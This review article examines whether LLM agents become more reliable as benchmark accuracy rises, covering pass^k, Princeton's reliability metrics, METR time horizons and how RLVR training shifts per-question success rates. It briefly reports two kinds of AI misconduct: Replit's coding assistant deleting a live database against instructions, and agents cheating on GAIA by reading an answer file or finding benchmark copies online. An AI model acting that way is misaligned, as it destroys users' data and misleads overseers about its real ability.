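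*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a better test of successive generations. It compared Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, using the same prompts, software and text limits. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. The paper then measured how often each model solved the tasks that it had solved in at least two runs. Newer models solved such tasks more often on four of the five main benchmarks and, with a different set of models, on a collection of hacking exercises. The exception was HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

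Their scoring was generous, though, because a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Comparisons between different developers' models give the view weaker support. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, *GRADUS* (2026) found the same overall ranking by average score and by pass^3. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.90 and scored 0.82 on pass^3, compared with 0.86 and 0.76 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 and 0.73 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. A model trained with reinforcement learning was one point behind Opus on average but four points behind on pass^3.

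The two rankings were less similar on *FinancialAuditBench*. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came first and second on both measures, but across all 11 models the rank correlation between the average and pass^8 was about 0.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest average, 28%, but its pass^8 of 18% was the same as that of Grok 4.6, which averaged 47%.

Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer GPT-6 Astra is more consistent depends on the task. Both averaged 44% on *FinancialAuditBench*, but pass^8 was 18% for Sol and 13% for Astra. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, and pass^20 was 22.0% for Sol and 46.9% for Astra. Astra ranked second on pass^20 but fifth by average score. Both pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used each task's observed success rate in place of *p*, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.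 Princeton researchers also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### When the benchmark is a poor guide

The bound applies to questions drawn from the same mix as the benchmark's. Suppose a model averages 99%, and a user's work resembles only 5% of the questions. All of the failures could fall in that 5%, giving the user a failure rate of 20%. The guaranteed chance of ten correct answers in a row would then drop from 90% to about 11%, even if attempts are independent.

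Contamination, where benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, causes a similar problem. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark and always gets those questions right, a score of 99% means it gets 98% of the others right. Its failure rate on new questions is then 2% instead of 1%, and the simple bound for ten attempts falls from 90% to 80%.

Faulty marking matters more as scores rise. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, notes that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits. If a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark that wrongly accepts its answers to 0.5% of the questions, its true failure rate is 0.6%, and the simple bound for 100 attempts falls from 90% to 40%. Rejecting correct answers makes a model look worse than it is. If a benchmark does this on 0.5% of the questions,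 even a perfect model can't score 99.9%.

### How small errors add up over a long task

An agent may need 100 correct steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, steps are independent, and any error makes the task fail, the agent finishes about 37% of its tasks (0.99^100). AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

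Sinha and colleagues use the same calculation to support the opposite conclusion. If p is now the chance of completing a single step, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is approximately

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, while one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693 steps at the same rate. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a single-step benchmark, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

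The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. With the same step accuracy, the agent could finish up to 99% of its tasks if the errors were concentrated in a few of them, or none if every task contained exactly one error.

Sinha and colleagues tested how step accuracy holds up in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Every model except the smallest in each of two families was nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its attempts to contain an error.

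Step accuracy itself fell, partly because the models' context contained their own earlier mistakes. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of previous turns, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped. Larger models were more accurate with a long, correct record, but errors in the record still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem. A near-perfect score on the first turn therefore did not guarantee accuracy on later turns, where the model was continuing a different text.

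With reasoning, models could also complete far more steps in a single response. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy on each step. These are all 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is much more uniform than real work.

Other studies find that short tests are a poor guide to long outputs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ranked ten models by average success on short tasks and again on very long ones, and the two rankings differed substantially. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models start with fewer factual errors but lose accuracy faster as their text gets longer. This weakens the view less than it seems to, because a model that gets most facts wrong from the start has little accuracy to lose. Qwen3-1.7B deteriorated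 faster than Qwen3-0.6B, but evidence still supported a larger share of the 1.7B model's claims on all three tests, for example 13.4% against 8.7% on FActScore.

### Whether agents catch their own mistakes

Defenders of the view reply that an error need not make a task fail if the agent notices and repairs it. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step. Over 100 independent steps, these repairs raise its chance of success from 37% to about 90%.

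*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, supports this view. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to "greater reliability", "ability to adapt to mistakes", and better reasoning and tool use.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, as the multiplication of independent errors implies. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

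success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

where t is the length of the task and T is the time horizon. A constant risk corresponds to κ = 1, and a falling one to κ below 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6–0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this as evidence against his original assumption.

Error correction would produce such a curve, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length, even without correction. The curve also implies that a model can achieve high reliability only on shorter tasks than a constant risk would predict. For a model with a ten-hour time horizon, a constant risk implies 99% success on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With κ = 0.7, the limit is under a minute and a half. Few measurements exist at these extremes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*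 similarly estimated in March 2026 that the 50% horizon on such software tasks was between a month and several years, but that the 90% horizon was "much lower".

Experiments that let models revise their work provide more direct evidence. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on modifying code that sets up cloud computing systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, solved 34% of the 100 tasks on its first attempt. A fresh second attempt without feedback raised the share solved at least once to only 36%. With basic error messages and a count of passed and failed tests, the model solved 44% by its second attempt, and with the full test output it solved 64%. The researchers warn that the full output sometimes contained the expected values, so the model may have copied some corrections without understanding the problem.

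*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-pass code generation with two coding agents on 17 engineering simulation tasks. Most of the agents' gains came from more reliable results on tasks the models already solved some of the time. But the simpler agent raised pass@3 for all six models and pass^3 for only four. Claude Opus 5 with the other agent, OpenHands, had the highest pass^3, at 78.8%.

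Models have more trouble correcting errors without outside feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software showed models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain overstates self-correction, because a run still counted as a success if the model submitted the right answer and then abandoned it.

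*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied agents making business decisions over many steps and found that they rarely recovered after making one error. Step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Larger models were more accurate per step, but the correlation with size was modest, at 0.36. These findings don't directly contradict Hamilton's result, which concerns success on tasks of different lengths rather than accuracy from step to step within a run.

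## The view that reliability must be pursued separately

The opposing view is that developers need to treat reliability as a separate goal, because it will not improve quickly enough as average performance rises. Its main advocates are Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton University. In *New Paper*, they predict that reliability "will remain a barrier to deployment" unless researchers and developers work on it separately from accuracy.

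Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to stay well short of perfect accuracy, partly because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable for work that nobody reviews.

### What safety engineers ask for

The Princeton framework comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically and sensors to pass tests in extreme temperatures and turbulence. The aviation target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail.

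Rabanser and colleagues find that these fields all require the four qualities in their framework: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" to mean only that a system does limited damage when it fails.

An average score guarantees none of these unless it is close to 100%. Fixed and Loose, for example, differ completely in consistency. Two file-management agents could both score 80% even if one occasionally misnames a folder and the other permanently deletes documents. A benchmark that scores only the final booking will count an airline agent's task as a success even if the agent never checked the caller's identity before correctly changing the booking.

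The researchers acknowledge that their work is far from real safety certification. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Measuring that probability requires an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of demands, and AI agents have neither. The paper therefore calls its metrics a "working operationalization" rather than a new definition of reliability.

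It also argues that these metrics could have given early warning of several public failures, including when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The argument is plausible but weak as evidence, because it is easy to match a metric to an accident after the fact.

### How the Princeton study tested agents

The preprint covered 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models released over about two years, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

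The Princeton team tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which can involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. An answer must match the reference answer. τ-bench simulates customer service, and a task succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

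The protocol called for five ordinary runs of every task. The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

- GPT-4o reworded the instructions in five ways, adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- The software made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- The tools' names and data formats changed, while their content stayed the same.

After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also checked the logs for rule violations, such as an excessive refund.

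The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The score excludes safety because an average would hide rare but severe harm. Consistency is the average of three parts, which compare an agent's outcomes, actions and resource use from run to run. Whether an agent succeeds again on the same task therefore determines only a ninth of its overall score.

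Equal weights are hard to defend for any particular use. A customer who wants a correct refund cares little whether the agent made the same number of software calls as last time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the framework can change the weights or leave out dimensions, and *New Paper* adds that the team chose its metrics before running the experiments. Choosing them in advance guards against picking metrics to fit the results, but it doesn't make the overall score a good measure of repeated success.

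### What the study found

In both versions of the study, accuracy rose steadily with newer models while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest this difference may be because τ-bench offers a limited set of actions, while an agent on GAIA can go wrong in many more ways.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

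The update also closed several ways to cheat on GAIA. Agents could open a folder in which one file contained the correct answer, and some agents found copies of the benchmark online. Such shortcuts can raise accuracy without making an agent better at the work, so they could have exaggerated the gap between accuracy and reliability. Princeton reports that the general trend held after the fixes.

Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, where 1 means identical outcomes on every task. Agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary more in the order they take them. Most perform well when tools break, but rewording the instructions reduces accuracy by up to 24%, depending on the agent. It is odd that rewording affects agents more than technical faults do, though the study tested only a small selection of these faults.

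Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but often can't tell which tasks they got wrong. The test for this pairs one success with one failure and checks whether the agent gave the success a higher confidence rating. The 15 agents did so in between 54% and 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Another likely reason is that weak models fail consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. No agent with that accuracy could score below 0.44. The four more consistent agents are all about 75% accurate or better, which fits the opposing view that the best models are also the most consistent.

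### Whether better accuracy counts

A common objection is that the metrics factor out the improvement users care about. Suppose an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on the original instructions and from 45% to 81% on reworded ones. Its robustness score, the ratio of the two accuracies, is 0.9 before and after. Yet someone who words requests in their own way now sees the agent fail 19% of the time instead of 55%.

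*New Paper* replies that the team deliberately designed the metrics so that a gain in accuracy wouldn't automatically produce a gain in reliability, or vice versa. Accuracy describes how often an agent fails, and reliability describes how it fails.

The overall reliability score doesn't measure reliability separately from accuracy, since the two have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker. Most of that correlation comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93, compared with only 0.43 for outcome consistency.

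Predictability rises with accuracy because the study measures it with the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score by succeeding more often, even if it never learns to recognise a failure.

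The table compares two OpenAI models to show how large the effect can be. The GPT-5.2 scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GPT-5.5 scores come from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. The GPT-5.5 scores are almost certainly from τ-bench, because agents are generally more consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA and the model's other set of scores has a consistency of only 0.61.

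| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

More than half of the gain in overall reliability comes from predictability. But an agent that reported 87.5% confidence after every task would score 0.69 on predictability with GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.83 with GPT-5.5's. Better accuracy alone could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement in predictability. GPT-5.5 may still be better at judging its own work, but its predictability score can't show it.

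In the table, accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by 8, but reliability had less room to improve because GPT-5.2 already scored 0.81 on it. The two gains are closer in size when measured against the room for improvement. The failure rate fell by 48%, and the gap between reliability and a perfect score shrank by about 40%.

*New Paper* recommends something close to that second way of counting. It notes that the straight-line trend would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, but rejects that projection because going from 90% to 99% should be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If so, the percentage reduction in failures is the right measure, and by that measure GPT-5.5 improved almost as much in reliability as in accuracy on τ-bench. The exception is consistency, whose shortfall fell by only about a fifth, which supports the narrower claim that consistency lags behind.

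### Twenty-six tasks and a few runs

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with one kind of agent software, cover only a small part of what agents do. The tasks and runs are also few, and some agents appear from the published numbers to have had fewer than five runs.

Princeton reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2 on τ-bench. Five complete runs of 26 tasks can't produce either number. Three runs can produce both, with 47 successes in 78 attempts and mixed results on six tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% also fits three runs (62 of 78) but not five.

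If GPT-5.2 did have three runs, we can work out from the two numbers that it must have solved 12 or 13 of the tasks every time and failed seven or eight every time. Its pass^3 was therefore 46–50%, compared with an average of 60.3%. About a third of the total variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same task, so GPT-5.2 was closer to Fixed than to Loose.

With only 26 tasks, the margin of error is wide. If these tasks represent airline requests in general, the 95% range around an outcome consistency of 0.795 is roughly 0.65 to 0.94. One more task with a mixed result would lower the score by 0.034. With three runs, the score is also about 0.1 too high on average. A comparison of two neighbouring models on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence of which is more consistent. GAIA's 165 tasks give a better estimate, and the trend across 15 models is more trustworthy than a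 comparison of any single pair.

The researchers also point out that testing at temperature 0 may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured inconsistency without a composite score. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, which they call being a "hot mess". To find out, they split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

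error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all of its error comes from inconsistency.

For outcomes that are only right or wrong, this connects directly to the success probability *p*. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error on a question is 1 − *p*, which splits into

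1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance within a question. Over a whole benchmark with average score μ, error-incoherence is then E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − μ). Fixed has an error-incoherence of 0, while Loose has 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They usually collected at least 30 responses per question. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On the two knowledge tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between attempts, so some of the variance in those responses comes from the input.

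#### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer, on every kind of test. These questions were also harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty.

For each question, Hägele and colleagues divided a model's responses into those with more and less reasoning than its median for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer responses had substantially higher error-incoherence. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual. This doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because a response may be longer when the model has already made a mistake and is trying different ways to recover.

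When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short responses. The researchers suggest that a bigger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself. Making a model think less is therefore unlikely to produce steadier answers.

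#### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every difficulty group. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

Some of that rise may follow from the definition. For a single right-or-wrong question, variance as a share of error is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which equals *p*, the model's accuracy on that question. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on a hard question therefore raises its error-incoherence from 0.1 to 0.5. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different formula, based on the probability given to each option, so this relationship holds only approximately there. But Qwen3's accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, where this effect would be strongest.

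The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even as its answers become more consistent. If the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the share from variance doubles from 25% to 50%, the variance itself falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Hägele and colleagues are right that size alone seems unlikely to eliminate inconsistency, but their results don't show that a user of a larger model will encounter more of it.

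Other evidence suggests the opposite. The earlier comparison of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on finding faults in online services, ran each case three times. For those results, the right-or-wrong formula gives an error-incoherence of 34–38% for Luna and 15–21% for Sol. Sol was better on average, and its remaining errors were also more consistent. Sol solved more than 80% of the cases on average, so they may have been comparatively easy for it, which would fit the Qwen3 result on easy questions.

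In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The experiment involved only one simple function, though, and models built only for this purpose.

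#### Averaging several attempts

Averaging responses is a simple way to reduce variance, but it doesn't reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 responses from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging, like majority voting, therefore helps Loose but not Fixed, and it is of little use for actions that an agent can't undo.

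### Tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons also show how much performance drops when a user needs more than an even chance of success. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, and the length of those it completes 80% of the time.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
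| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |
| Ord's constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |

The last row uses Toby Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure, under which an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives

t / T = log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32

If its failure rate were constant, Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 h 49 min, would complete 93-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR estimated its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. For Mythos Preview, a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of at least 5 h 09 min, compared with an estimate of 3 h 06 min. In both cases, the horizon shrinks far more between 50% and 80% reliability than a constant failure rate would imply, which supports the view that headline capability overstates what an agent can do dependably.

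The same numbers suggest that progress at the higher standard has not been slow. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is almost seven times that of Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon also grew by a larger factor than the 50% horizon, unless Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is longer than about 33 hours. METR made the two estimates at different stages of its testing, so the comparison is rough. An 80% success rate is still low for work that nobody checks.

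METR fits one curve to results from many different tasks, so neither horizon measures whether a model will repeat a success. The curve would be the same whether a model's successes at a given length followed Fixed's pattern or Loose's.

Differences between tasks can also lower the ratio in the table. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for a model, with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour. Even if the risk of failure is constant within each group, the combined 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and the combined 80% horizon is 38 minutes. The ratio is then 0.24 instead of 0.32, although the model is no less consistent on any individual task than Ord's formula assumes. METR would have to estimate *p* for each task from repeated runs, and separate variation within tasks from variation between them, to find out how much of the gap between the two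 horizons a user would notice when repeating one task.

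## What fine-tuning does to the chance of success on each question

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises the average success probability on the training questions:

J = E[p]

J is highest when every *p* equals 1, so a model that reached the maximum would always answer those questions correctly. In practice, training stops well short of that, and J doesn't depend on how the remaining failures are spread across questions. An increase in *p* from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much to J as an increase from 0.9 to 1, and a gain on one question cancels an equal loss on another.

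Pass^k (all k attempts succeed) and pass@k (at least one does) weight the questions differently. The derivative with respect to *p*, the chance of success on a question, measures how much a small improvement on that question counts toward each metric. It is 1 for the average, kp^(k−1) for pass^k, and k(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k.

| Current *p* | Average score | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0005 | 3.43 |
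| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.43 | 0.0005 |

A developer who trained for pass^4 would gain almost 7,000 times as much from a small improvement at *p* = 0.95 as from an equal one at *p* = 0.05. Training for the average would reward both improvements equally.

### Two ways to raise an average

Two hypothetical training runs, sharpening and spreading, each involve a benchmark of three questions. Sharpening raises a model's chance of success on two questions it could already often answer and removes its slim chance on the third. Spreading starts with a model that always answers one question correctly and never answers the other two, and leaves it with a fair chance on all three.

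| | Success probabilities | Average | pass^4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sharpening | 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| After Sharpening | 0.95, 0.9, 0 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Before Spreading | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After Spreading | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Both runs raise the average, and Spreading doubles it. But after Spreading, the model gets the first question wrong one time in five, and it no longer answers any question correctly every time. Sharpening helps a user who needs four correct answers in a row, but it hurts one who can check 64 attempts and keep the best.

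The average therefore can't show whether training made a model more reliable. That depends on which of these patterns real training follows, and how RLVR estimates success partly explains which one.

### When all the sampled answers agree

The training software doesn't know *p*. It samples a small group of answers to each question, typically 8 or 16, and works from those. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group:

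A = (r − r̄) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, each r equals r̄ and each A is zero. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that such a group gives the model little or nothing to learn from. With G answers per group, the chance of this is

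p^G + (1 − p)^G

When a model has a *p* = 0.98 chance of answering a question correctly, all eight answers in a group are correct 85% of the time. The model receives no training on the question from those groups, although it still fails once in 50 attempts and a user would want those failures removed. At *p* = 0.999, the share of groups that provide no training is above 99%.

GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by s. When a group contains seven successes and one failure, the failure has an A of −2.65 and each success only 0.38, so a rare failure has a large effect when it occurs. If each answer is a single draw that is right with probability *p*, and training adjusts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then the average push on the log-odds equals the average value of s. For groups of eight, that is 0.46 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.05 at *p* = 0.98, so a question the model nearly always gets right receives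 about a ninth of the push.

The calculation is symmetrical, so a question with *p* = 0.02 gets the same weak push. At *p* = 0.01, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. Zhou argues that this is how models lose rare successes. All questions share the same parameters, so training on other questions keeps changing the model's answers to a question it rarely gets right. If those changes make the correct answer less likely, training can't reverse them until a correct answer appears in a group.

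Before training, researchers often remove questions that provide no signal. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) used only training questions that the starting model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. This saves computing time but also excludes questions that the model answers nearly reliably.

Questions also move into the silent zone during training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on about 7,500 competition problems. They sampled eight answers per problem and went through the set 20 times. The share of problems with at least seven correct answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Their main runs used REINFORCE, an older method that compares rewards with a running average instead of the group's average, so it can still train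 on groups in which all the answers are right. Under GRPO, many of those groups would have contributed nothing to training.

### Success rates move towards the ends

The best-known evidence on how RLVR changes a model's chance of success on individual questions comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics, they sampled many answers to each problem at temperature 0.6 from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

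The trained models always did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two other trained models led by nearly 30 points on a hard competition test with one attempt, but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

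With that many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had a success rate above zero but below 5% on 25 problems, and it produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution to 23. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on the coding tests, where lucky guesses are even less likely because a program has to pass every unit test.

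Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that the curves cross because RLVR pushes the success probability *p* towards 1 on some problems and towards 0 on others, as in Sharpening. This polarisation raises both the average and pass^k but lowers pass@k for large k.

Yuan and colleagues published scores that can be used to check the effect on reliability. They drew 256 answers per problem and reported pass@1, which is the average score, and pass@2. Subtracting pass@2 from twice pass@1 gives pass^2. The table shows these scores for MATH-500, a test of 500 problems similar to those in the training set.

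| | Average score | pass^2 | pass@2 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5% | 52.8% | 76.2% | 96.2% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.0% |

The average rose by 13 points, and the chance of two correct answers in a row rose by more than 20. The variance within questions fell from 0.117 to 0.042, which took it from about half of the total variance to about a quarter. The model was therefore halfway between Fixed and Loose before training. On this test, RLVR made single responses considerably more reliable, by more than the average score suggests.

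Results on hard problems changed in the same direction but started much lower. On the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GRPO raised the average from 7.4% to 10.8% and pass^2 from 3.4% to 6.5%. Pass@256 fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of only two problems. Yuan and colleagues also trained each model only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

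RLVR does more than make a model's choice of words less random. Rath and colleagues describe a test in which Yue's team raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's. This narrowed the gap between the two models at high k but didn't close it, so training had made some correct answers rarer in a way that more random sampling can't reverse.

An answer that a model finds once in 128 attempts is almost useless to someone who asks once and can't check the result. A model can therefore serve nearly all chatbot users better even if its pass@256 falls.

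### Training past the point of benefit

Yuan and colleagues use the term "overtraining" for updates that can no longer improve the measure a developer cares about. If that measure is pass@256, overtraining starts almost at once. A problem with *p* = 1/8 already has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so a single success in a group of eight suggests that more training on the problem won't improve it. But a user who needs four correct answers in a row will get them only about once in 4,000 tries. Most of the improvement in pass^4 therefore comes from updates that count as overtraining for pass@256.

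In their results, further training eventually made the model more reliable on the problems it had practised but no better on new ones. After the fifth pass through the training problems, the success rate on those problems kept climbing, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while the score on MATH-500 levelled off at about 72%. Averaged across Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the average score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 passes, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

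The researchers propose a remedy that drops problems from training once the model gets at least half of its eight attempts right. It kept pass@256 on MATH-500 at 96.6%, slightly above the starting model. But its pass^2, calculated by the same subtraction, was 69.6%, compared with 73.3% for ordinary GRPO. The remedy protected rare successes by taking training away from problems the model was close to mastering, and the researchers warn that it lowers single-attempt accuracy.

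Zhou's experiments suggest that this downside isn't inevitable. He trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds, and evaluated each version with 256 answers per problem. Ordinary GRPO raised the average from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. In a second version, when the starting model had failed a problem in all eight attempts, he skipped the normal training on it and kept the model's answers close to the original ones. This version reached an average of 29.0% and a pass@256 of 73.0%.

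The drop under ordinary GRPO was only 0.8 points, about as much as results typically differed between seeds, so it is weak evidence that the model lost any overall coverage. Zhou reports a 39-point drop in pass@256 on "boundary" problems, which the starting model solved less than 10% of the time but could usually solve given enough attempts. However, Zhou counts 654 lost problems in this group and only 201 among all problems, which can't both be right if they refer to the same 3,000-problem test. It is plausible that losses concentrate on rarely solved problems, but better data is needed to show it.

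### Whether RLVR adds abilities

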